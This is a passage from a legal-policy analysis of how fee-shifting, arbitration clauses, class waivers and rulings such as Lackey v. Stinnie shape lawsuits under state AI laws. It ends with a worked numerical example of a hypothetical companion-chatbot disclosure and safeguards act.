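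A class waiver would remove almost all of the chatbot company's $20 million exposure in California in the missing-notice example. Even if 200 of the 20,000 users filed separately and all of them won, the company would owe $200,000 in damages. The fee clause would then matter much more than in a class action. An arbitrator who applies SB 243 can order the company to pay a winning user's lawyer. At 25 hours per case and $400 an hour, fees for the 200 users could reach $2 million. A drafter who expects companies to use class waivers should therefore include one-way fee-shifting and state that it applies in arbitration.

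Some people can still go to court despite an arbitration clause. Children can usually cancel their contracts, although a company may argue that a parent agreed too. People who never accepted the terms, such as a visitor recorded by someone else's AI device, can generally sue. The federal act also exempts transportation workers engaged in interstate commerce, which may cover some of the truck drivers who sued under BIPA. A clause signed by a user does not bind the attorney general, because the government never agreed to it. The Supreme Court used this reasoning in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) when it allowed a federal agency to seek damages for a worker who had agreed to arbitrate.

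### Mass arbitration

In these clauses, companies had often promised to pay most of the arbitration fees so that the process would look fair to consumers. Plaintiffs' lawyers found they could use that promise against the companies, because when one law firm files thousands of individual claims at once, the company owes a fee for each.

Suppose 5,000 users file $1,000 claims over the missing notice, each with a 20 percent chance of success, and the company owes $500 per case in filing fees. The expected awards total $1 million, and the fees total $2.5 million. Even if defending the cases cost nothing, the company would do better to settle for anything up to $3.5 million before it pays the fees. This would be a strategic settlement because the amount would depend more on the fee schedule than on the merits.

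In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate more than 5,000 claims by its couriers, at a cost of about $9.5 million in fees. The couriers' law firm, now called Keller Postman, is one of the two firms Texas later hired for its case against Meta. Amazon faced some 75,000 arbitration claims, many alleging that its Alexa voice assistant had recorded people without consent. In 2021 it dropped its arbitration clause, which let those users sue as a class again.

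The tactic doesn't always work. Almost 50,000 people filed BIPA claims against Samsung over face scans in its photo software, and the arbitration provider billed the company more than $4 million. In *Wallrich v. Samsung* (2024), the Seventh Circuit refused to make Samsung pay. The claimants had not proved they were Samsung customers with an agreement to arbitrate, and the contract left fee disputes to the arbitration provider.

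Companies have rewritten their arbitration clauses to handle similar claims in batches, so that most people wait while arbitrators decide a few cases. Batching can save everyone money, but in 2024 the federal appeals court for California refused to enforce Ticketmaster's rules, which could bind people to decisions in a few test cases they had no chance to take part in. Arbitration providers have also changed their fee schedules so that companies owe less at the start of a mass filing.

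Mass arbitration gives clients formal control over settlements but little protection. Each client has to agree to a settlement, but a firm that recruited 5,000 clients through online ads can't discuss the offer at length with each of them. No judge reviews the deal or the fee, and the terms are usually confidential. A settlement doesn't bind users who never signed up, including those who never saw the ads, but they get nothing from it.

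### How far a state AI law can resist

A state can't exempt lawsuits under its AI law from arbitration agreements. The Supreme Court held in *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark* (2017) that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state rules that single out arbitration, even indirectly. California tried to punish employers who made workers sign arbitration agreements, but a federal appeals court blocked that law in 2023. Only Congress can create an exemption, as it did in 2022 for sexual assault and sexual harassment claims.

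The state has more freedom to regulate how arbitration works once someone files. California requires a company to pay its arbitration fees within 30 days and lets the consumer or worker return to court if it doesn't. The California Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Hohenshelt v. Superior Court* (2025), after reading it to excuse delays that were not willful. The rule stops a company from demanding arbitration and then refusing to pay for it. It also puts more pressure on a company facing a mass arbitration, so a legislature might also require lawyers to verify each claim before filing.

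A state can also protect the right to ask for an order that benefits the public. California courts won't enforce a contract that bars people from seeking such an order in any forum, and a federal appeals court held in 2019 that the Federal Arbitration Act allows this rule. A user whose damages claim must go to arbitration might still be able to ask a judge to order the company to restore the notice for everyone. The fee clause should cover that request too.

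The boldest option is to let users sue for civil penalties on the state's behalf, as California's Private Attorneys General Act lets workers do over labor violations. In *Viking River Cruises v. Moriana* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer can send the worker's own part of such a case to arbitration. California's highest court decided the next year that the worker can still pursue the part about other employees in court. Under a similar AI law, a user might have to arbitrate the claim about their own missed notice but could seek penalties in court for the other 19,999 people.

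Such a law would restore much of what a class waiver takes away, but as with Proposition 65, lawyers could give up penalties owed to the public in exchange for their own fees. California requires a judge to approve settlements of these labor cases and the parties to send them to a state agency. A legislature that copied the right to sue would need to copy those checks too, and to set the penalties with 20,000 users in mind.

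## When the government is sued and has to pay fees

People sue public bodies over their use of AI, for instance when software cuts a disabled person's benefits, and companies sue to block state AI laws. The same federal fee clause usually covers both kinds of lawsuit, so a rule that helps a poor family sue over an algorithm also helps a large company trying to block a chatbot law.

### State and local governments

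Section 1983, a federal civil rights law, lets people sue anyone who violates their federal rights while acting with state or local authority. A challenger that wins can collect attorney's fees at market rates under section 1988, even if it is wealthy. Under *Christiansburg*, a losing challenger owes the government's fees only if the suit was groundless. States are normally immune from paying money in federal court, but the Supreme Court held in *Hutto v. Finney* (1978) that this immunity does not block fees under section 1988.

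Section 1988 does not help a resident whose county ignores a state AI law, because breaking a state law does not by itself violate a federal right. To let residents sue a public agency that runs a chatbot without the required notice, a bill should expressly cover public agencies, waive their immunity and authorize fee awards.

Companies may also have trouble collecting fees if their only argument is that federal law preempts a state's AI law. Section 1988 allows fees only in suits under section 1983 and a few other civil rights statutes, and many preemption claims fall outside section 1983. A company that adds a substantial constitutional claim based on the same facts can usually seek fees even if it wins on preemption alone. Companies therefore have a financial reason to add a free speech claim.

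### Federal agencies

Section 1983 does not apply to federal agencies acting under federal law. A person who sues one usually relies on the Equal Access to Justice Act of 1980, which is less generous in three ways.

The government can lose a case and still owe no fees if its position was "substantially justified." In *Pierce v. Underwood* (1988), the Supreme Court interpreted this to mean justified enough to satisfy a reasonable person. This defense is especially useful in AI cases, where the law is often unsettled and an agency can argue that its mistake was reasonable.

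The act also caps the hourly rate at $125, although judges can raise the cap for inflation, which had brought it to about $250 by 2024. They can go higher if the case needed a rare skill. A lawyer who understands machine learning might qualify for a higher rate, but only if the case required that knowledge.

Finally, the act excludes wealthy winners. An individual can collect fees only if their net worth is $2 million or less, and a business only if its net worth is $7 million or less and it has no more than 500 employees. Charities don't have to meet the net worth limit. A large AI company that defeats a federal rule therefore normally pays its own lawyers, while a small startup might recover its fees.

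Suppose a veteran's lawyer spends 200 hours proving that an agency's software wrongly reduced a disability payment, and the market rate is $500 an hour. Section 1988 would allow a fee of $100,000 if it were a state agency, but the capped rate for federal agencies would reduce the fee to about $50,000. If there were also a one-in-four chance that the judge would deny the fee because the federal agency's position was substantially justified, the lawyer's expected fee would fall to about $37,500, even if the veteran was certain to win.

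### Losing the fee when the government gives in

A government can also avoid paying fees by giving up before the challenger becomes a "prevailing party" under the fee statute. In *Buckhannon Board & Care Home v. West Virginia* (2001), a company that ran care homes challenged a state rule requiring residents to be able to get themselves out of danger. The legislature repealed the rule while the suit was pending, and the judge dismissed the case as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. The company asked for fees under the catalyst theory, which treats a plaintiff as the winner if the suit prompted the defendant to change its conduct. Most federal appeals courts had accepted that theory, but the Supreme Court rejected it 5–4, holding that a plaintiff prevails only if a court has ordered or approved the change.

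That left open what happens if the challenger wins a preliminary injunction before the government gives in. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that question in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025). Virginia automatically suspended the driver's licenses of people who failed to pay court fines, and a group of drivers sued. One of them, Damian Stinnie, lived on food stamps and disability benefits and sometimes slept in his car, according to a Harvard Law Review comment also titled *Lackey v. Stinnie*. In December 2018 a judge found that the drivers would probably succeed and temporarily barred the state from enforcing the law against them. About four months before trial, the state's motor vehicles commissioner asked the court to dismiss the case or put it on hold because the legislature was likely to repeal the law. The legislature repealed it in April 2020. The injunction had let the drivers keep their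 licenses for 16 months, and the repeal made that permanent, but the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that they were not prevailing parties.

The same could happen with an AI law. Suppose a state requires chatbot companies to remove certain political content, and a trade group sues. Its lawyers charge $500 an hour and work 200 hours before the first hearing. Their total reaches 1,000 hours when they win a preliminary injunction a year later, and 1,800 hours if the case goes to a final judgment. The table shows what the state would owe under three rules. The middle column shows the rule nearly every federal appeals court applied before *Lackey*, at least where the injunction gave the challenger real and lasting relief.

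| What the state does | After *Lackey* | Most appeals courts before *Lackey* | Catalyst theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeals the law before any ruling | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Defends for a year, loses the preliminary injunction, then repeals | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Agrees to a court judgment after the preliminary injunction | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Continues and loses | $900,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
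| Continues and wins | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under *Lackey*, the state owes no fee whether it repeals the law in the first week or after a year of litigation. It can defend a doubtful law, repeal it if a judge blocks it, and still leave the challenger with a $500,000 bill. The trade group can probably spread that cost among its members, but a few residents challenging a benefits algorithm can't. Their lawyer may turn down the case if winning early could mean going unpaid.

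### What the justices disagreed about

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, relied on legal dictionaries from around the time Congress passed section 1988. They define the prevailing party as the one that has succeeded when the case is finally settled. A preliminary injunction rests partly on a prediction, which can be wrong. In an earlier case, protesters won a preliminary injunction that let them form a peace sign naked on a Florida beach, but they collected no fees because the judge later upheld the state's clothing rule. Roberts reasoned that a repeal can't turn a temporary win into a final one, because the court itself has to make the relief last.

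Justice Jackson's dissent, which Justice Sotomayor joined, used the same dictionaries to reach the opposite result. She read their definitions to mean that the prevailing party is whoever is ahead when the case ends, whatever ended it. She pointed out that plaintiffs can collect fees after a consent decree, a settlement that a judge turns into a court order, even though the judge may never decide who was right. Congress had also written "final order" into other fee statutes, so it could have done the same in section 1988. Her reading fits the purpose of section 1988 better, since a preliminary injunction granted on Friday gives full relief to someone who only needs to join a march on Saturday.

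They also disagreed about whether governments would repeal laws to avoid fees. The majority called that concern speculative and noted that a claim for damages lets a case continue after the government repeals the law. That answer works for suits against cities, which can owe damages under section 1983, but is weak for challenges to state laws, because section 1983 doesn't allow damages against the state itself and individual officials often have immunity.

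The majority also noted that a defendant can't end a case just by promising to stop. It has to be "absolutely clear" that the conduct won't resume. This rule gives some protection to a person challenging an agency's algorithm, because the agency could easily switch the software back on. It gives much less to a company challenging a statute, since judges usually accept that a legislature won't reenact a law it has repealed.

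Jackson's best evidence was that the commissioner had urged legislators to repeal the license law because that would end the suit and save his department "costly legal fees." He may have meant the cost of his department's own lawyers rather than a fee award to the drivers. But the federal appeals court covering Virginia had ruled in 2002 that a preliminary injunction could not support a fee award, so the state already had reason to think it would not owe the drivers' fees if it repealed the law.

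The state's lawyer argued that paying fees for preliminary injunctions would create the opposite problem, because a government that already owed a fee would have less reason to repeal the law. In the example, repealing the law after the injunction would cost the state $500,000 under the earlier rule. Continuing the case would cost $900,000 if the state lost and nothing if it won, so it would expect to pay less in fees by continuing if it put its chance of losing below about 56 percent. The argument has some force when the case is close, but the state would also have to pay its own lawyers for another year, which makes continuing less attractive.

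*Lackey* gives challengers a reason to prolong cases too. The trade group has spent $500,000 that it can recover only by winning a final judgment, so it may oppose a sensible compromise or rush to trial before the legislature meets. The Harvard Law Review's *Lackey v. Stinnie* reports that Roberts himself raised this point at oral argument. It also notes that the first court to deny fees because of the ruling did so in a church's suit over COVID-19 restrictions, so the rule affects both conservative and liberal challengers.

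### Paying for suits that prompt a change

Congress can restore the catalyst theory, and it has done so for public records suits. After *Buckhannon*, federal agencies could refuse to release records, fight the requester in court, and then release them just before a judgment to avoid a fee. In 2007 Congress amended the Freedom of Information Act to allow fees where the suit led to a "voluntary or unilateral change in position by the agency," provided the claim was not insubstantial. The change matters for people affected by government algorithms because they often need an agency's records to tell whether its software treated them wrongly.

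The objection to the catalyst theory is that a government might have to pay the fees for a worthless suit because it happened to change its policy at the same time. California's courts, which kept the theory for some state-law claims, have tried to prevent this. In *Graham v. DaimlerChrysler* (2004), the state's highest court required a plaintiff to show that the suit had merit, that it caused the change through the threat of victory rather than its nuisance value, and that the plaintiff had reasonably tried to settle before suing.

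A state legislature can adopt these conditions for claims under its own AI law, though it can't change section 1988. Suppose a resident writes to a benefits agency that its software is miscounting income, and the agency ignores the letter. The resident sues, and the agency fixes the software a month later. Under a catalyst clause, the agency would pay the resident's attorney's fees for that month. If it had fixed the software after the letter, it would pay nothing. The clause would therefore give the agency a reason to fix the error early, while a rule like *Lackey*'s lets it wait without owing a larger fee.

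The disadvantage is that judges would have to decide why an agency changed its position. A drafter could limit disputes over this by including a presumption that the suit caused any change made within, say, six months of the complaint, unless the agency had already announced it.

### What studies of fee awards show

Fee clauses don't seem to have caused a large increase in suits against governments. In *Explaining Constitutional Tort Litigation* (1988), Schwab and Eisenberg looked for a jump in civil rights suits after Congress passed section 1988, the fee clause for those suits, in 1976 and found little sign of one. But the number of suits doesn't show whether the fees led lawyers to take better or more difficult cases. Fee clauses also have little effect on the many civil rights plaintiffs, especially prisoners, who sue without a lawyer.

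Taking fees away may have had more effect. *The Procedural Attack on Civil Rights* (Albiston and Nielsen 2007) surveyed public interest organizations about *Buckhannon*. Jackson's dissent cites the study as evidence that the ruling discouraged both organizations and private lawyers from taking civil rights cases. The majority dismissed the survey as self-reported. The organizations do have an interest in fee awards, and their answers can't show how many good cases nobody brought. But court records can't show that either, because they don't record when a lawyer turns down a case.

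A researcher could get better evidence by comparing regions. From 2002 to 2023, challengers in Virginia and the other states of the Fourth Circuit could not collect fees for winning a preliminary injunction, while those in most other states sometimes could. If Fourth Circuit states were more likely than other states to repeal a law after losing a preliminary injunction, that would suggest governments respond to the fee rule.

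Data on payments by federal agencies are incomplete because Congress ended government-wide reports on awards under the Equal Access to Justice Act in the 1990s and didn't require them again until 2019. Most awards go to people who contested a denial of Social Security or veterans' benefits, and many are small. The act therefore reaches the kind of person a faulty benefits algorithm would hurt, but the payment data don't show how many people failed to find a lawyer at the capped rate.

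### Idaho's budget tool

*K.W. v. Armstrong* shows how long a challenge to a public algorithm can last. Idaho used a formula to set Medicaid budgets for adults with developmental disabilities who live at home or in the community. They sued in 2012 after the state cut their payments. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable and arbitrary that it violated their right to due process. The state then settled and promised to replace the formula, aiming to finish within two years.

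When the state had not finished after three years, both sides asked the judge for a deadline. The state eventually asked for January 2024, but the judge chose June 2022. Each side then claimed to be the prevailing party. The state asked the disabled adults to pay it about $99,000, and argued that if they won fees instead, the judge should cut the amount by 75 percent. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho awarded the adults $115,380 and the state nothing. The adults' lawyers had worked 337.8 hours at $250 to $350 an hour. The award covered only the dispute over the deadline, not the years spent proving that the tool was unlawful.

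The state missed the new deadline too, and still had not replaced the tool when the judge held it in contempt in March 2025, eight years after he approved the settlement. One reason was that Idaho had chosen software whose publisher refused to show the user's manual to the people who would be assessed. The judge ruled that the state had to disclose the manual in some cases, and the publisher stopped working with Idaho. A legislature can prevent this by requiring agencies to get disclosure rights before they buy software that affects people's benefits.

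In the settlement at issue in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2025), each side had agreed to pay its own lawyers for ordinary monitoring, so delay cost the state little. That arrangement must have seemed reasonable when everyone expected monitoring to last two years. The judge ordered the state to pay for one year of monitoring to give it a reason to move faster. He did not order more because the state had made serious efforts and he thought the question of contempt was close. A better settlement would have made the state pay for monitoring after the first missed deadline.

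The state also argued that it couldn't be in contempt because no court order required it to follow the settlement. The judge had approved the agreement at a hearing in 2017 but forgot to sign the order the two sides had drafted, a mistake he fixed eight years later. Since *Buckhannon*, a missing signature can also endanger the fee, because a private settlement that no court has adopted may not make the plaintiffs prevailing parties. Anyone settling a suit over a public algorithm should make sure the judge signs an order containing the terms.

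### What companies recover when they defeat a state law

X Corp., which runs the social network X, sued over California's AB 587 in 2023. The law required social media companies to report to the attorney general on how they handled content such as hate speech and disinformation. A trial judge refused a preliminary injunction, but in 2024 an appeals court held that those reporting rules violated the First Amendment. California agreed to a permanent injunction against them and to pay $345,576 in attorney's fees and costs, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis *SB 251* (2025). In exchange, the company dropped its challenge to the rest of the law, as law professor Eric Goldman notes in *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*.

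The judge signed that settlement as a judgment on 4 March 2025, one week after *Lackey*. If the legislature had repealed the reporting rules before then, X would probably have lost its claim to fees, because it had won only the right to a preliminary injunction. In return for paying the fees, California got a settlement that protected the remaining provisions from further challenges by X.

Other challenges to state laws have cost California much more. A law that Governor Newsom signed on 27 September 2026 provides $7.39 million to pay claims from eight lawsuits, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2597* (2026). The table compares some of those payments with the two cases above.

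| Case | What the plaintiffs challenged | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| *K.W. v. Armstrong* | Delay in replacing Idaho's budget tool | $115,380 |
| *X Corp. v. Bonta* | Reports on social media content | $345,576 |
| *Junior Sports Magazines v. Bonta* | Limits on advertising guns to minors | $900,000 |
| *Personal Care Products Council v. Bonta* | Cancer warnings for titanium dioxide | $1.5 million |
| *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* | Cancer warnings for acrylamide in food | $2.775 million |

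The 2026 law doesn't separate fees from other costs. But plaintiffs in suits like these ask a court to block a law rather than award damages, so most of the money probably went to lawyers. The last two cases concerned warnings under Proposition 65, the California law that resembles an AI notice law. A company can object on free speech grounds to a warning it considers false or misleading. A legislature can reduce the risk of such a challenge by requiring notices to state only plain facts, such as that the user is talking to a machine, and to leave out disputed claims about danger.

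California has also lost two cases over election deepfakes, which are realistic but false AI-generated images, audio or video. A federal judge ruled against AB 2655, which imposed duties on online platforms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. The same judge then struck down AB 2839, which restricted people's distribution of deepfakes, the Daily Journal reports. Both were final trial-court rulings, so *Lackey* should not prevent the challengers from collecting fees if the rulings are upheld on appeal.

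NetChoice, a trade group for large internet companies, has challenged laws on children's use of social media in many states. Its claim to fees depends on how far each case has gone. In Arkansas, it won a permanent injunction in March 2025, and the judge gave it until 19 May to ask for fees (PacerMonitor, 2025). The state appealed. NetChoice won only preliminary injunctions in Georgia (Fortune, 2025) and, in February 2026, in Virginia (Bissell, *Court Hits Pause on Virginia’s Social Media Restrictions for Minors*). Neither state would owe NetChoice fees under section 1988 if it repealed its law at that stage.

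Even a final judgment in the trial court may be overturned on appeal. NetChoice won a permanent injunction against Ohio's law (Corn-Revere and Sperlein, 2025, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression*), but an appeals court ruled for Ohio in June 2026 (Masnick and Gellis, *Netchoice stories*). A challenger that loses on appeal is no longer the prevailing party, so a state that expects to win there has good reason not to settle the fee early.

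### Whether fees deter bad laws

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, points out that a state that passes an unconstitutional law has to pay for it, and that in X's case California's taxpayers paid. Because taxpayers pay, the deterrent is weak. The payment to X was less than $1 in every $500,000 of the state's general fund spending, which is more than $200 billion a year. The legislators who voted for the law paid nothing themselves and may have gained votes.

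The social media laws suggest that the risk of paying fees doesn't stop legislatures from passing laws that courts may strike down. A court had already preliminarily blocked Arkansas's law in August 2023, and Georgia and Virginia passed their own laws in the next two years. They didn't necessarily ignore the risk, since they may have expected to win, as Ohio later did. But fees of this size would rarely deter a legislature from passing a popular law.

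Fees are more likely to affect a small town. Suppose a town with a yearly budget of $10 million limits the use of AI cameras in local shops. A camera company threatens to sue, and its lawyers would cost $900,000 through a final judgment. If the town puts its chance of losing at 30 percent, its expected cost is $270,000, but an actual loss would take 9 percent of a year's budget. The town may drop the rule, even though it is probably valid, because it can't risk owing the full amount. Towns could share that risk through insurance or reduce it by copying a rule that a court has already upheld.

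The size of a fee award is also a poor measure of how bad a law was. A court can strike down a careful law because the constitutional question was new, and a harmful law can survive because nobody sues. Goldman, quoted by AEI, said other large internet companies had apparently planned to comply with AB 587 instead of challenging it. X could have paid for its own lawyers, so the prospect of recovering fees probably mattered less to X than it would to a small company or to people like the Idaho plaintiffs.

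For claims under its own AI law, a state can reflect this difference by adopting the wealth limits in the Equal Access to Justice Act but not its low hourly rate. People harmed by a government algorithm could then find lawyers, while large companies would pay for their own. The state could also take the fee from the budget of the agency that broke the law, as the federal act does, so that the officials who can fix the problem have less to spend. But the legislature should cap the fee for small agencies that serve poor people, so that it doesn't come out of those people's benefits.

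### Clauses that make challengers pay

Some legislators have gone further and tried to protect a law by making its challengers pay legal fees. Texas's SB 8, a 2021 abortion law that private citizens enforce by suing, included a fee clause for suits against any of the state's abortion restrictions. California copied the clause the next year in SB 1327 and applied it to challenges to gun laws.

Under both clauses, anyone who asks a court to block such a law, along with their lawyers and law firm, can have to pay the defending side's legal fees. The defending side counts as the prevailing party if a court dismisses any of the challenger's claims, "regardless of the reason." That side can sue for the fees up to three years after the case ends, even if the judge in the original case held the clause invalid. California added that a challenger can never be a prevailing party under the clause or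 the related state fee rules.

A clause like this would increase the trade group's losses in the earlier chatbot example. The group has spent $500,000 to win a preliminary injunction, the state repeals the law, and the judge dismisses the case as moot. Under *Lackey*, the group already has to pay its own legal fees. Under the wording of these clauses, the dismissal would also make the state the prevailing party, so the group and its lawyers would owe the state's legal fees. If those fees were $400,000, the group and its lawyers would lose $900,000 in total.

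In *Miller v. Bonta*, gun owners and advocacy groups challenged California's clause in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California. They showed that some plaintiffs had dropped claims in exchange for the government's promise not to seek fees, that others had decided not to sue, and that some couldn't find lawyers. This evidence came from people who wanted the clause struck down, but it described specific cases, and such effects are to be expected when lawyers might personally have to pay the other side's fees.

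California's attorney general refused to defend the clause. Newsom defended it, although he had signed it in response to Texas and still thought Texas was wrong. In December 2022 the judge held that the clause violated the right to take a grievance to court and conflicted with section 1988, which Congress wrote to encourage civil rights suits. He permanently barred state officials from using the clause.

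The judge did not decide whether the Texas clause is valid, but noted that Texas, unlike California, does not declare that a challenger can never prevail. The Texas clause has also had fewer federal suits to deter since June 2022, when the Supreme Court ended the federal constitutional right to abortion.

A legislature that attached such a clause to an AI law would probably face the same objections, and might have to pay the fees of whoever defeated the clause. The clause would also deter the wrong people, since a large developer can risk a $400,000 bill more easily than a civil liberties group or a lawyer working alone.

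## Testing a draft clause on a worked case

The Companion Chatbot Act, a hypothetical state bill, would require a company to tell users that its chatbot is not human and to have crisis safeguards that direct users to help and keep the chatbot from encouraging self-harm. Suppose one company violates both requirements. A faulty update removes the disclosure for 200,000 users, and 20 children are injured because the safeguards are missing. Every number in the table is an assumption except the totals, which are calculated from the rows above them.

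| Assumption | Missing disclosure | Missing safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 200,000 users | 20 children |
| Average harm | $5 | $100,000 |
| Total harm | $1 million | $2 million |
| Chance that officials act | 5% | 5% |
| Penalty if they do | $5 million | $5 million |
| Chance of a class settlement | 50% | No class |
| Size of that settlement | 5% of exposure | No class |
| A family's chance of winning | Not applicable | 70% |
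| A family's legal costs | Not applicable | $150,000 |

The drafter wants the expected sanction, the chance of enforcement times the amount the company would pay, to come close to the harm.

### 200,000 missing disclosures

If only officials can enforce the act, the expected sanction for the missing disclosure is $250,000, a quarter of the $1 million harm. Suppose a testing system that would have caught the fault costs $400,000. The company saves $150,000 by going without it, even though the system would have prevented the harm.

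Now suppose the draft lets each user claim $1,000 in a class action without proving a loss. The company could owe $200 million, and settling for 5 percent of that would cost $10 million. If the chance of such a settlement is 50 percent, the expected sanction is $5 million, five times the $1 million of harm. The company might spend $3 million on extra checks to prevent that harm, or stop offering the chatbot in that state.

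If each conversation counts as a violation, as each fingerprint scan once did in Illinois, and each user had 50 conversations, exposure rises to $10 billion. Few chatbot companies could pay even 5 percent of that. Character.AI had between $50 million and $100 million in assets when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). The winning bids for its platform and for a package of licenses and legal claims total just over $52 million, the company reported in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The $10 billion exposure is about 190 times that total, and the bids still need the bankruptcy court's approval. Once a claim exceeds everything a company owns, multiplying it by 50 adds little to the settlement.

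A limit on the total can bring the sanction closer to the harm. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), Polinsky and Shavell argue that courts should ordinarily make a company pay more than the harm only when it has a significant chance of escaping liability. Here the company has a 50 percent chance of paying nothing, so a settlement should cost it $2 million. A cap that brought settlements down to that amount would make the expected sanction $1 million, equal to the harm.

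It is harder to say which cap would do that. If the company still settled for 5 percent of its exposure, the cap would have to be $40 million. But a company that can afford to lose will probably settle for a share closer to its real chance of losing. If it paid half of the maximum, a $4 million cap would be enough. The $4 million cap seems the better starting point, because the 5 percent assumption comes from a claim too large for the company to pay in full.

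Congress has used such a cap in the Truth in Lending Act, which requires lenders to disclose the cost of credit. The text on govinfo removes the minimum recovery for each person in a class action and limits the class to $1 million or 1 percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. The limit covers any "series of class actions arising out of the same failure to comply", so lawyers can't avoid it by filing several suits. The wording is worth copying, but the amounts may be too low. Under that formula, a chatbot company with a net worth of $50 million could owe at most $500,000. Even if any settlement were for the full amount, a 50 percent chance of settlement would give an expected sanction of $250,000, no more than officials achieve alone.

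### 20 injured children

A family with a $100,000 claim and a 70 percent chance of winning expects $70,000 from a judgment. Under the American rule, it pays its own $150,000 in legal costs whether it wins or loses, so it loses $80,000 on average by suing. Under one-way fee-shifting, it pays those costs only if it loses, which lowers its expected costs to $45,000 and leaves it with an average gain of $25,000. Most such cases would settle, but a company has little reason to make a good offer to a family that can't afford a trial.

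With these odds and costs, a suit is worth filing under the American rule only if the harm is above about $214,000. Under one-way fee-shifting, the threshold is about $64,000. The fee clause therefore determines whether people sue over harms between those two amounts. A family with a $3 million claim would sue without the clause. A user who lost $5 would not sue even if the lawyer were free, because the lawsuit would take too much time.

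For small claims, which have to be pooled, the most important part of the clause is the fixed sum per person. The 200,000 users lost $1 million in total, so a lawyer paid a quarter of the recovery could earn at most $250,000 and might first have to prove what each user lost. A fixed sum removes the need for that proof and determines the total recovery. A sum of $1,000 would not help the injured children, whose claims are already a hundred times larger.

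The family's expected gain of $25,000 depends on accepting a 30 percent chance of owing $150,000, which many families couldn't do. If the lawyer takes that risk instead, a 70 percent chance of a $150,000 court-ordered fee amounts to expected pay of $105,000. Adding a third of the child's damages would raise that to about $128,000, still less than the $150,000 the work is worth. Multiplying the court-ordered fee by 1.5 would raise the expected pay to $157,500 without taking anything from the child. The draft should therefore allow such a multiplier for claims of this size.

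Families could also share costs. Suppose $100,000 of each family's $150,000 in costs would pay for the same expert analysis of the safeguards. If all 20 families split one analysis, each would pay $5,000 for it and $50,000 for its own lawyer. Each family would then gain $15,000 on average by suing, even under the American rule. A fee clause matters less when injured people can find one another, but parents rarely know which other children a chatbot has harmed.

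The next table shows what the company should expect to pay under four versions of the draft. The private versions all let an injured person claim actual damages if they exceed $1,000. The last row assumes that every family sues and none shares costs or receives a multiplier.

| Version of the draft | Missing disclosure, harm $1 million | Missing safeguards, harm $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Officials only | $250,000 | $250,000 |
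| $1,000 per person, no cap, no fee clause | $5 million | $0 |
| $1,000 per person, capped total, no fee clause | $1 million | $0 |
| $1,000 per person, capped total, one-way fees | $1 million | $3.5 million |

The $3.5 million consists of $1.4 million in damages and $2.1 million toward the families' legal fees. It exceeds the $2 million of harm, but it isn't over-enforcement, because the families also spend $3 million on lawyers as a result of the breach, which brings their total cost to $5 million.

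In the second row, the disclosure rule gets too much enforcement and the safeguards get none. A company responding to those incentives would assign its engineers to the notice rather than the safeguards.

The uncapped version could also reduce what injured children recover if the company went bankrupt. Suppose families did sue and won $2 million, the disclosure class won $200 million, and the company had $20 million left to pay both groups, whose claims had equal priority. Everyone would receive about 10 cents on the dollar, so a child awarded $100,000 would get about $9,900. If a cap held the class to $4 million, the company could pay everyone in full.

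Lawsuits don't have to be the main cause of such a failure. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that Character.AI had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs.

### Which assumption changes the ranking

The capped version performs best for the missing disclosure partly because the cap was chosen to fit the assumptions. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the capped settlement at $2 million. "Closest" means that the expected sanction differs from the harm by the fewest dollars.

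| Changed assumption | Total harm | Officials only | No cap | Capped | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | $250,000 | $5 million | $1 million | Capped |
| Harm of $2 per user | $400,000 | $250,000 | $5 million | $1 million | Officials only |
| Harm of $20 per user | $4 million | $250,000 | $5 million | $1 million | No cap |
| 20% chance that officials act | $1 million | $1 million | $5 million | $1 million | Tie between officials and capped |
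| 15% chance of a class settlement | $1 million | $250,000 | $1.5 million | $300,000 | No cap |
| Uncapped settlement at 1% of exposure | $1 million | $250,000 | $1 million | $1 million | Tie between no cap and capped |
| 2 million users | $10 million | $250,000 | $50 million | $1 million | Capped, but far too low |

The ranking is most sensitive to the assumed harm per user. The capped version is closest only if the average harm is between about $3 and $15. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much a missing chatbot notice harms a user, and the average could hide large differences, since most users may lose nothing while a few spend months confiding in what they think is a person. Before choosing a cap, a legislature could commission a survey asking users whether they knew they were talking to a machine and, if not, what they would have done differently.

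The next assumption to test is the 50 percent chance of a class settlement. Below about 17 percent, the uncapped version is closer to the harm than the capped one, and some evidence suggests the chance is that low. An article in the Consumer Financial Services Law Report (2015) describes 562 class actions studied by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency. Only 15 percent reached a final class settlement. In 60 percent the class received nothing, because the plaintiff settled individually or withdrew. The article argues for arbitration over class actions, and an individual settlement still costs the company something. But the 15 percent covers only suits that were filed, while the assumed 50 percent also has to account for the chance that nobody sues. A fixed $1,000 per person and an easily proved breach would attract more suits than an ordinary consumer dispute, so the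 true figure probably lies between 15 and 50 percent. At 30 percent, the capped version gives $600,000 and the uncapped one $3 million.

Public enforcement would have to be four times as likely as assumed to match the capped version. *Data Protection Day*, by noyb, a European privacy group that presses for stronger enforcement, found that on average 1.3 percent of cases before EU data protection authorities ended in a fine. At that rate, the expected sanction here would be $65,000. The comparison is rough, since some of those cases involved weak complaints, but the rate also leaves out breaches that never reached an authority. American officials may do better against prominent companies. Zweifel-Keegan sees attorneys general as newly willing to act quickly against AI developers.

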